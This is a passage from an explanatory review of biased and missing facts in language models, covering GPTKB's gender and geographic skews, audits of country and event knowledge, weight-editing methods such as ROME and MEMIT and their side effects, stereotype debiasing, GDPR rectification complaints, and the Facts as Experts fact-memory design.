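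The project has since produced two more versions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5*. For version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) took the facts from GPT-5.1 and used the smaller GPT-5-mini to recognise names and decide which referred to the same thing.

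| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| "Female" values | 15,000 | 196,000 | 34,000 |
| "Male" values | 8,000 | 168,000 | 70,000 |
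| Women per man | 1.9 | 1.16 | 0.49 |

Version 2.0 is smaller partly because it separates things that share a name and merges different names for one thing. Earlier versions identified things mainly by their names, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* could share an entry. When the researchers treated every distinct name in the new data as a separate thing, the Eurozone had 365 members. Their new procedure reduced this to 30, though the correct number was 21.

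The accuracy figures exaggerate the improvement. For all three versions, another language model judged a sample of triples against web search results. It rated 61% of the first version's triples "plausible", meaning that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For version 2.0, the judge could write its own search queries and saw a description of each subject that GPT-5.1 itself had written. Without those descriptions, three judges rated between 76% and 84% of triples true. The judge whose setup was closest to the earlier setup found 79.9% true and 19.9% false, compared with 75.5% and 19.5% for version 1.5. So GPT-5.1's facts may be only slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1's.

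Some of the errors come from the extraction process rather than the model. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples from version 1.5 that they couldn't verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong, often because the model had substituted something related. Another 9 had a dubious relation, probably because the merging program had combined two relations that meant different things. In one of these, the "method" of a television series was its identification number in a film database.

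### Why did the gender ratio reverse?

The first two versions of GPTKB contain more women than men, but version 2.0 contains twice as many men as women. Hu et al. and Ghosh et al. both attribute the earlier excess of women to OpenAI's efforts to remove gender bias during training. This explanation would fit the excess of women in stories written by post-trained models. But OpenAI hasn't published the training details that would confirm it, and there is a simpler explanation for at least part of the excess in GPTKB.

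The ratio counts only people whose gender appears in the model's output. These were about 22% of the people in version 1.5, while the first version had only about one gender value for every twelve people. Suppose a model's output includes 400 male politicians and 100 female ones, but gives the gender of only 20 of the men and 60 of the women because a politician's gender seems more notable when she is a woman. The extracted facts will then show three women for every man. The measured ratio for politicians in version 1.5 was 3.12.

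First names support this reading. The researchers classified 47% of the first names in the first version as male and 37% as female, although "female" values outnumbered "male" ones by almost two to one. The model evidently listed more men but gave a gender for more women. Ghosh and colleagues marked as false ChatGPT's answer that it probably knew more men than women, but that answer may therefore have been right.

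Selective labelling doesn't fully explain the gender ratios. If models stated gender mainly when it was unexpected, male nurses and female software engineers would be overrepresented. Version 1.5's ratio of women to men is 1.16 overall, but 39.5 among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers. The ratios for both occupations follow the stereotypes, although the samples are small, with about 1,500 gender values for nurses and 700 for software engineers.

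The later fall to 0.49 is harder to explain. GPT-5.1 may contain facts about a different mix of people, or its post-training may have changed when it mentions gender. The method also changed. Version 2.0 includes a description of the subject in each request, which could affect which facts the model lists. Dividing the totals in the table gives 24 triples per subject, against 16 in version 1.5, and a longer list is more likely to include someone's gender even when it is unremarkable. But the first version had 35 per subject and the largest excess of women, so length can't be the whole explanation. Duplicates are also an unlikely cause, because the average woman would need 2.4 times as many entries as the average man to turn a ratio of 0.49 into 1.16.

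Running the new procedure on GPT-4.1, or the old one on GPT-5.1, would separate the model's effect from the method's. The 2024 paper applied one procedure to several models but compared only their size and accuracy. Even a controlled run couldn't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, because OpenAI hasn't released the base models. For now, the reversal isn't good evidence that OpenAI's models have become more biased against women, nor was the earlier excess good evidence that they had been biased in women's favour.

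The geographic skew is more consistent, with the United States far ahead of China in all three versions despite changes of model and method. The first version has 119,000 people with American nationality and 3,000 with Chinese. In version 1.5, Americans make up 31.5% of stated nationalities and Chinese people about 1%. For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues report 86,000 for the USA and 1,000 for China, without specifying what they counted. The method probably widens the gap, because the prompt for recognising names accepts only English names in Latin script, so the crawl may never follow up a name in Chinese characters.

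### Asking the same question about everyone

An auditor can compare groups fairly by asking the same question and changing only its subject. This brings back availability bias, but it rules out differences that arise only because the model's output covered different topics for different groups.

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models to name the coauthors of 1,596 scholars. The sample covered ten fields and eight regions, with about equal numbers of scholars from the top and bottom quarters by citations, and everyone had more than 100 citations. For a scholar whose real coauthors have the surnames B, the score is

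DNE = (number of names in B that match a name the model gave) / (number of names in B)

DeepSeek R1, the largest model, scored 0.21 for highly cited scholars and 0.09 for less cited ones when Google Scholar was the reference. It scored 0.70 and 0.35 when the reference was OpenAlex, a database that lists many more coauthors.

These scores are too generous. Two surnames matched if they were more than 60% similar, so "Kim" would match "Lim". OpenAlex also lists 172 coauthors per scholar on average, compared with 15 in Google Scholar, so a wrong guess has many more real names it could match. Raising the threshold to 90% and using Google Scholar reduces DeepSeek R1's scores to 0.11 and 0.03, which means recall is poor for everyone but the relative gap is wider.

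The gap between highly cited and less cited scholars varied by model and region. With Google Scholar as the reference, it was not clearly significant for DeepSeek R1 in Sub-Saharan Africa or for Mixtral in North Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training text represents less cited scholars in these regions comparatively well. However, the same result would appear if the models had stored little about even the most cited African scholars, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a region is well represented.

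Country statistics allow a cleaner comparison, because nearly every country has a population and an unemployment rate. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models from 2023 on 11 World Bank statistics for about 200 countries. It measured error as |a − b| / max(a, b), where a is the model's answer and b the true figure, so answering 40 million for a population of 50 million gives an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income. The study excluded the roughly 11% of responses that yielded no number, so these errors don't reflect how often models declined to answer.

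The models in WorldBench are obsolete, but the gap between Britain and Nigeria in *NaijaFacts* shows that the problem persisted in 2026.

Events show a similar pattern. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, started from Wikipedia's pages on the notable events of each year in 22 countries, and generated questions from the news articles those pages cited. They tested nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States in 12 of the countries, and the largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Restricting the test to events before 2023, which all the models could have learned about, reduced the largest gap only to 40 points. (*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports the same direction of bias when models check claims.)

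Average accuracy for a country had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its GDP and only 0.15 with its population. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on how much text a country generates rather than its population. GPT-4.1 beat the next best model by 14 points overall but by only 2 on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from more recent training.

*TiEBe* also tested the effect of language by translating the questions. Translation changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average for 10 of 16 countries, but accuracy fell sharply for questions about Ethiopia in Amharic and about Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin. The models had answered some of those questions correctly in English, so anyone auditing only in Amharic would have mistaken a language problem for missing knowledge. The benchmark probably also understates some gaps, because it includes only events that Wikipedia's editors recorded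 and whose sources were still online.

A model may also omit things it has stored facts about. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had three small open models recommend universities to 360 invented students, who differed in nationality, gender and economic class. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for institutions in the United States and Britain, which have about 19% of the universities in the ranking used in the study. India has 46 universities in that ranking, and the models recommended at most one of them. The paper supports one of its composite scores with an article by "Jane Doe and John Smith", apparently a placeholder, so its composite scores need some caution, but the raw shares don't depend on that score.

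The students asked for places where they had a good chance of admission, and a model could know a great deal about an Indian university and still not suggest it. We therefore can't conclude that the models had never learned about Indian universities. When the researchers asked for universities accessible from the student's region, Nigerian universities became more prominent but Indian ones did not. This bias is in which universities the models select, and adding true facts about Indian universities to a store might not change it.

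More recent models still leave a lot out when asked for a complete answer. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the songs by one performer that were nominated for a particular award. Of the 34 models tested, the best scored below 37% without extended reasoning, on a measure that penalises missing items, false items and bad formatting. Scores were much higher when models were given the relevant Wikipedia page, so most of the difficulty was recalling the items. The questions were about popular subjects. A model asked to list the engineers who have built footbridges in Kenya would presumably do worse and leave out people like Wanjiru.

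### What an outside audit can establish

A specific, correct answer is strong evidence that a model's weights store the fact. If a model with no search tool names Wanjiru as the designer of the Mill Road footbridge when asked in several different ways, and doesn't also credit her with bridges she didn't design, it must have learned the fact in some form.

A wrong or missing answer is much weaker evidence of what a model knows, because models often fail to recall facts they have encoded, as Calderon and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what a model knows. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because questions about Britain and Nigeria share the same clumsy wording. But they don't show whether the facts about Nigeria are absent or just hard to recall. If the facts are absent, they have to come from new training or an outside source.

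Outsiders also usually cannot tell at what stage a bias entered the model. Gadhia and colleagues could trace one through training because the intermediate versions of OLMo 3 and its training data are public. Only OpenAI could do the same for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Users encounter the bias whatever its origin, and an audit can measure how often.

GPTKB comes closest to letting people read a model's facts row by row, but it is a copy of those facts. If version 2.0 had a triple crediting the footbridge to the director of Wanjiru's firm, anyone with a download could replace his name with hers in a few seconds. GPT-5.1 would still name the director, because the edit would not change its weights.

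## Can a biased fact be edited or erased inside the weights?

OpenAI could try to change GPT-5.1's weights so that it names Wanjiru as the designer of the footbridge. Retraining a large model to correct one sentence would be far too expensive. Model editing instead changes a small set of chosen parameters. The best-studied editing methods can usually make a model state a new fact, but they often also change what it states about other people, and the old statement can remain in the weights.

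### Finding the place to edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, started from a question about where a model looks facts up. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each statement in three ways:

1. They left the statement alone and recorded the numbers that every layer computed.
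2. They added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.
3. They kept the noise but put back one of the recorded lists of numbers.

Restoring the layer 15 list for the last piece of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Each layer has an attention block, which copies information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Restoring a feed-forward block's output at the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

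Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers work like a key-value store. The key k is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, and the value v is a list that encodes what the model has learned about it. A weight matrix W connects them, so that Wk ≈ v. To insert a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME sets

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

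The numerator of Λ is the difference between v\*, the value the editor wants, and the value the matrix now produces. C equals KKᵀ, where K holds the keys already in use, and it limits how much the edit changes the matrix's output for those keys. Nobody has a list of them, so the researchers estimated C from Wikipedia text. They found v\* by searching for a value that made the model output the new object while keeping its completions of "[subject] is a …" close to the originals.

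The same formula can edit the toy memory, whose weights are 3, 1, −1 and 3. Suppose an editor wants to move Wanjiru, whose code is (1, 1), from Nyeri to the town with the code (2, 4). Her output must change by (2, 4) − (4, 2) = (−2, 2). With her key and the director's in the memory, C⁻¹k\* is (½, ½) and the denominator is 1, so ROME subtracts 1 from both weights in the first sum and adds 1 to both in the second. The weights become 2, 0, 0 and 4, so Wanjiru now gets (2, 4) and the director still gets Leeds.

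The edit does affect a third person, whose code is (1, 0). The memory used to give (3, −1) for that person and now gives (2, 0), half the change meant for Wanjiru. The more a person's code overlaps with hers, the more her edit changes the output for that person. If a model gives similar codes to people of the same nationality or profession, an edit to one of them will tend to change the others too.

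### How well does one edit work?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they compiled, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They used falsehoods because a model can't already have learned them. An edit succeeds if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. It generalises if this also holds when the statement is reworded. It is specific if the model's answers about similar subjects, such as other physicists, don't change.

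ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once and named the result MEMIT. It assumes that the existing weights W₀ already fit the old facts as closely as possible, in the sense of least squared error, and looks for the weights that would best fit old and new facts together. The change is

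Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between the wanted and present values, and C₀ is an estimate of the old keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count. ROME stores the new value exactly, whereas this formula compromises between the new facts and the old ones. In the toy memory, it would move Wanjiru's birthplace only halfway, to (3, 3). MEMIT partly makes up for this by spreading each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J).

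| GPT-J on CounterFact | New fact preferred | Also in other wordings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one fact | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 facts | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new sentence, taught GPT-J the fact but made it get neighbouring facts wrong. ROME did far better on single edits but no better than chance after 10,000. MEMIT still worked at that scale, though its specificity fell by about 10 points. When MEMIT was used to insert 10,000 true facts from another dataset, the edited model gave the right answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time when the prompts were reworded.

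Corrections rarely arrive in one batch, though. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time, and MEMIT's specificity declined continuously as the edits accumulated. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The designer of the Mill Road footbridge is" doesn't change what it writes after "Wanjiru designed the", which needs its own edit.

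Newer editors exist, but *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

### Who loses when someone else's fact changes?

A specificity score of 74% counts every damaged neighbour equally. If the damage fell mostly on one group, an edit that corrected one person could make the model more biased overall. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to check this, with 3,516 edits to five kinds of biographical fact: field of work, native language, citizenship, gender and place of birth.

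They compared three editors on GPT-J: fine-tuning with a limit on how far any weight could move; MEND, which trains a separate small network to propose weight changes; and MEMIT. They also applied MEMIT to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters.

For the effect on other people, they picked test subjects who really had the new value. If an edit changed the native language of the engineer Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English, they might ask about Barack Obama's. The measure of confidence is

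D = P(new value) − P(old value)

and the result is D after the edit minus D before it. If the model gave English 0.70 and Dutch 0.10 for Obama before the edit, and 0.55 and 0.20 after it, D fell from 0.60 to 0.35, a change of −0.25. The researchers averaged these changes by race, region of origin and gender.

This test would miss the damage if an editor made "English" more likely for everybody, because every test subject speaks English. The same flaw probably explains why MEND's gender edits appeared to raise confidence by about 0.9 in every racial group tested. A test on people who really had the old value would have been harder to pass.

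Halevy and colleagues emphasise losses in confidence for Asian and African subjects, which are clear in MEND's citizenship edits on GPT-J. Average confidence fell by 0.28 for people of East Asian origin and 0.20 for people of African origin, but only 0.02 for North Americans. The other editors fit this pattern less well. Fine-tuning reduced confidence in birthplaces slightly more for white subjects (0.12) than for Black subjects (0.10). With MEMIT, confidence in native languages fell most for Western Europeans (0.08) and people from the Middle East (0.07), and rose slightly for Africans.

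The researchers applied MEMIT to all five models and counted the combinations of group and property, such as "Black subjects, citizenship", in which average confidence fell.

| Model | Race (of 30) | Geographic origin (of 35) | Gender (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 2-chat | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Mistral-instruct | 10 | 9 | 3 |

Mistral-instruct did worst, with falls in 33% of combinations for race, 25.7% for geographic origin and 37.5% for gender. These percentages count combinations rather than edits or people, so the 37.5% is three combinations out of eight, all concerning men. The falls were small, with none of the statistically significant ones larger than 0.014, so the percentages reflect how widely the damage spread more than how severe it was.

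According to the paper's discussion, gender edits reduced the models' confidence in the genders of Asian, Black and several other groups of subjects, but its figures hardly support this. Nearly all the changes by race are increases, and for GPT-J, two tables by region give the same numbers with opposite signs.

### What changing a person's gender did to their work

The edits had larger effects on other facts about the same person. After editing a model to reverse someone's gender, Halevy and colleagues checked whether it still ranked the right field of work above all other candidates. GPT-J did so 24% of the time before any edit, 17% after fine-tuning, 7% after MEMIT and 2% after MEND. With MEMIT, accuracy fell by 31 to 33 percentage points in Llama 2 and both Mistral models, but by only 6 in Llama 2-chat. Editing field of work had almost no effect on gender, which the models still got right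 for nearly everyone.

It is tempting to read this as stereotyping: tell the model that a physicist is a woman and it stops believing she is a physicist. The figures are compatible with that, but they record only whether the answer was right, not which field replaced it. Editing the place of birth did similar harm, lowering accuracy on work by 29 points in both Mistral models and 38 in Llama 2. So at least part of the loss looks like general damage to what the model had stored about the person. Either way it would be bad for Wanjiru. A model that knew she was a civil engineer but called her "he" might, once edited, get her gender right and her profession wrong. (Every gender edit in this test was false, and a true correction might do less harm.)

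Three annotators also compared texts that GPT-J wrote before and after 252 MEMIT edits. They scored each pair 1 if a flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. After gender edits, sexism scores averaged 0.51. After citizenship edits, mostly from European countries to Asian, Middle Eastern or African ones, xenophobia scores averaged 0.17, with smaller rises in racism, classism and unprompted religious content. One text written after an edit described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat".

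Some of that 0.51 probably reflects sexism already in the model. Most of the gender edits changed the subject from a man to a woman, and the guidelines defined sexism largely as negative or stereotyped statements about women, which a text about a man has little opportunity to include. The study didn't compare the edited texts with GPT-J's ordinary texts about women, so its results don't show how much sexism the edits added and how much they exposed.

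### Does an edit erase the old fact?

In the toy memory, the edit erases the old birthplace, since nothing in the weights 2, 0, 0 and 4 still gives Nyeri for Wanjiru. But a real model may be able to reach a fact by several routes, and ROME changes only one layer.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether the original facts survive editing. Their mask is a grid of ones and zeros the same size as an edited weight matrix, and multiplying the two entry by entry removes the weights wherever the mask has a zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the original answer more likely than the edited one, while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behaviour unchanged. They then applied it to edits not used in training.

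| Editor and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Original fact preferred again | Same top prediction as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

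Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original fact at most 7% of the time. The mask was trained on other facts, so it can't have supplied the original ones, which must still have been somewhere in the model.

Holmov and colleagues also looked at how the edits had hidden the original facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's signal about 35 times as strong as usual, and attention blocks in later layers then concentrated on it. Later feed-forward blocks behaved much as they had for the original fact. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, so the method seems to depend on this amplified signal.

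This is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT mostly suppress facts instead of erasing them. But the mask failed on 18% to 32% of the unseen edits, and some of those original facts may have been erased. The study didn't test MEND or newer editors such as AlphaEdit.

CounterFact edits suppress a true fact, whereas an edit that corrects a model suppresses an error. A model edited to credit Wanjiru would probably still contain the director's name as the footbridge's designer, and anyone with the weights and a suitable mask could recover it. Suppression may also be why edits don't spread to related facts. For example, the same model might still list the footbridge among the director's achievements.

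### Lowering a stereotype is a different job

Someone who edits a fact knows the correct answer to insert. For example, Wanjiru is the only correct way to complete "the designer of the Mill Road footbridge is". But no single answer would correct the model's tendency to call unknown engineers "he", because that tendency is a probability spread over thousands of people.

Suppose that 85 of every 100 little-known engineers are men, and that a model with no other clue writes "he" 85% of the time. On average, it uses the wrong pronoun for about 13 of the men and 13 of the women. If an editor lowers the probability of "he" to 50%, the model gets 7 or 8 of the women wrong, but 42 or 43 of the men. The errors fall less heavily on women, but there are nearly twice as many, and Wanjiru still has an even chance of being called "he". Someone has to decide whether that is an improvement, because the facts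 in an encyclopedia can't settle it.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, settle the matter by aiming for 50%. Their training items come in threes. "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" is stereotyped, "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" is anti-stereotyped, and "Girls tend to be more fish than boys" is meaningless. Small editor networks, similar to MEND's, learn to produce weight changes that minimise

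KL(Pₛ ‖ Pₐ) + KL(Pₐ ‖ Pₛ) + λ KL(Pₘ before ‖ Pₘ after)

Pₛ, Pₐ and Pₘ are the model's probabilities for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless sentences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first two terms push the model to give the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences similar probabilities. The last term, weighted by λ, discourages changes to the probabilities of the meaningless sentences.

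The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable than its opposite. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

| Type of bias | Stereotype score before | After | Sensible preferred to meaningless, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.25 | 49.18 | 95.81% | 82.39% |
| Race | 65.01 | 53.51 | 92.47% | 80.70% |
| Religion | 60.87 | 51.13 | 91.33% | 81.31% |

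No earlier method in the comparison brought the gender score below 65. The edit somewhat harmed the model's language ability, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect as little to none. On the gender items, the edited model preferred nonsense in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%. Accuracy on general tests fell less, from 80.8% to 78.9% on one set of knowledge questions and from 70.0% to 65.2% on a reading test.

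The scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the choice of words. Before any editing, Mistral's gender score fell from 70 to 48 when the researchers replaced words such as "soft" with near-synonyms. Editing then raised the score on the new words to 58. A score near 50 on one list of words is therefore weak evidence that the stereotype has gone.

Such editing may also even out sentences that are true on average, and a model that stops recognising a real difference between groups would score lower on Wang and colleagues' DiffAware metric.

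### Can a small edit reach a stereotype?

In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of BERT on the same Wikipedia sentences, but swapped the gendered words so that one copy saw only stereotyped pairings, such as women with childcare, and the other saw only the reverse. They pruned each copy down to its most important weights. The two sets of remaining weights differed in fewer than 0.5% of positions, mostly in the last layers.

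Those positions turned out to control much of the bias. The researchers moved the weights there towards or away from the other copy's:

θ′ = θₜ + α((θᵣ − θₜ) ⊙ b)

θₜ is the copy under edit, θᵣ the reference copy, and b a mask that picks out the chosen positions. Varying α shifted the bias smoothly, and at α = 2 one of three bias tests registered none. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights did almost nothing. Nearly all the edited models lost only about 1% or less on two language tasks, although one variant, which deleted the weights whose values differed most, did serious damage.

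So a stereotype can sit in a small, identifiable part of a model, at least when researchers have recently trained it in. A bias from BERT's original training may be more spread out. Lutz and colleagues also edited a third copy, trained on separate Wikipedia text without any swapping. Moving it away from the stereotyped copy reduced its bias, but moving it towards the anti-stereotyped copy gave mixed results. They tested only BERT, with 110 million parameters, and considered only male and female as genders.

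### What debiasing does to other facts

Reducing a stereotype would not be worthwhile if it also erased the model's facts. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested for this in BERT and GPT-2. They trained the models further on Wikipedia text and on copies of it with gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he", mostly by adding a few new parameters and freezing the old ones. The most effective version, which added less than 0.3% to the models' parameters, lowered BERT's gender score from 57.3 to 51.7 on one benchmark and from 60.3 to 56.0 on another.

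They then measured how often the model's ten most likely words included the right answer to a factual prompt. The methods that added parameters largely preserved factual recall, lowering this rate by at most 6.8 percentage points across four sets of facts. GPT-2 often improved, perhaps because it was being trained on more Wikipedia text.

The worst result, and the most important here, was BERT's on Google-RE, a set of facts about where and when people were born and where they died. Recall fell from 28.7% to 22.0%, a loss of almost a quarter. This may be because swapping genders in an encyclopedia produces false sentences about real people, though GPT-2 was trained on the same kind of text and improved on this set.

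The method also worked poorly on biases other than gender. In three of the eight tests on race and religion, none of the versions with added parameters significantly reduced bias. One version raised BERT's score for religious stereotypes on one benchmark from 63 to 83. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that this is partly because of the word lists, since terms for race and religion are fewer and more ambiguous than gendered words such as "he" and "she".

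### The right to have a false statement corrected

In Europe, a company may have a legal duty to correct what its model says about someone. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI on these grounds.

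The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. A model that never learned a person's birthday may guess it, in which case the weights hold no false date to replace. ROME or MEMIT could insert the right date, but Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model can still make up other plausible facts about the subject.

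In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false data might still be inside the model. The mask results make the same objection reasonable for an edited model, because a company could show that the false answer had stopped appearing but not that the weights no longer contained it. Deleting an entry from an external store would be easier to verify. Training a model to forget a person is a separate technique, which benchmarks such as TOFU test.

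The right to rectification applies to data about an identifiable person. Wanjiru could use it to challenge a biography that called her a man, but not the model's tendency to describe engineers as men by default.

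## How does an explicit fact memory work, and what did the first one show?

In 2020, Verga and colleagues connected a language model to a store of editable facts, rather than editing the model's weights, and called the result Facts as Experts. They renamed the model FILM (Fact Injected Language Model) in the published version, *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The model could use new facts without retraining, but the 2020 version usually failed when a new fact contradicted its training text.

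### The argument for trusted sources

Verga and colleagues begin with the problem that models storing facts in their weights need so much text to cover those facts well that developers have to include unvetted web pages. If developers trained a model only on carefully chosen reference works, most facts would appear too rarely for it to retain them, judging by how much repetition Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed.

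A fact store needs only one entry per fact. Someone with the planning documents could enter (Mill Road footbridge, designed by, Wanjiru), and the entry would have the same form and standing as one about the Golden Gate Bridge. Coverage would depend on what people choose to enter rather than how often a fact is repeated on the web. The store can also hold facts missing from text, such as the details of an unreleased product, or facts that are hard to extract from scientific and legal documents.

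The argument holds even if the trusted sources are somewhat biased, as long as people can find and correct a wrong entry more easily than a wrong association in the weights, which is very plausible. But a correct entry helps only if the model uses it when its weights alone would lead to a different answer, and that depends on how the fact memory is connected to the weights.

### A vector for every entity

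Facts as Experts extends Entities as Experts (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020), an earlier Google model designed to keep knowledge about different people and things apart. An ordinary model has to work out from the words "Charles" and "Darwin" that a sentence is about the naturalist and not the Charles River or the city of Darwin. Entities as Experts has a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each of a million entities in Wikipedia. It learns these vectors from Wikipedia's text, where hyperlinks show which entity a name refers to.

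Suppose the input is "Charles Darwin was born in [blank] in 1809". The model has twelve layers, and it consults its entity memory after the fourth. It takes its representations of the first and last pieces of Darwin's name, h_start and h_end, and computes

m = Wₑᵀ[h_start ; h_end]

u = Σ wᵢeᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(eᵢᵀm) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼᵀm)

The semicolon joins two lists end to end, Wₑ is a learned matrix, and eᵢ is the vector for entity i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the entities that best match m. If the model has identified Darwin correctly, u is nearly the same as his vector. The model converts u to the right length, adds it to the representation of his name, and passes the result to the remaining eight layers.

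On one set of trivia questions, this model answered 53.4% correctly, compared with 50.1% for a general-purpose model with thirty times as many parameters. Extra training on names and dates raised the larger model's score to 61.6%. The smaller model's accuracy was much lower when the answer appeared fewer than 100 times in the training text. It also depended on identifying the right entity. When asked which early aviator flew a plane named Jason, the model mistook "Jason" for the Greek hero and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson.

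Both weaknesses matter for Wanjiru. She has no Wikipedia page, so she has no vector, and Févry and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't handle entities outside its fixed list. If a better-known person shared her name, the model might retrieve that person's vector instead. Even when someone does have a vector, it can carry associations from the text it came from.

### Finding the stored fact

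Facts as Experts adds a second memory for triples. It groups all triples with the same subject and relation into one item, which has a key (s, r) and a set of objects {o₁, …, oₙ}. The key (Charles Darwin, born in) leads to the set {United Kingdom}, while (United Kingdom, has city) leads to a long list of cities. The model computes a vector for each key from the vectors of its parts:

a = Wₐᵀ[s ; r]

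Here s is Darwin's vector from the entity memory and r is a learned vector for "born in". Adding a fact takes no training because a program that has vectors for the subject, relation and object can compute the new key and attach the object to it.

After the last layer, the model turns its representation of the blank into a query and compares the query with every key:

v = W_fᵀ[h_start ; h_end]

score of a key = aᵀv

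This time h_start and h_end belong to the blank, not to Darwin's name. The model can retrieve several keys and average their contents, but the experiments used only the highest-scoring key. If that key is (Charles Darwin, born in), the model retrieves {United Kingdom}.

It then combines the objects in the set into a single vector:

f = Σ αᵢoᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(oᵢᵀz) / Σₗ exp(oₗᵀz)

The vector z is another query computed from the blank. With only one object, α is 1 and f is the vector for the United Kingdom. With several objects, the surrounding words influence which one gets the most weight, so Liverpool might outweigh other British cities in a sentence about the Beatles.

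Biases in the training text can re-enter at this step. Suppose the store correctly lists both Wanjiru and the director as designers of a bridge. The store doesn't rank them, so the weights α determine whose name the model gives, and those weights depend on vectors and matrices that the model learned from text. The model could therefore regularly name the man even if every triple were correct.

### Choosing between the store and the model's own prediction

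A store never contains everything, so the model needs a way to answer without it. Verga and colleagues added a "null" key with an empty set of objects, which the model should retrieve when no stored fact applies. The probability of that key is the mixing weight λ:

λ = P(null)

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

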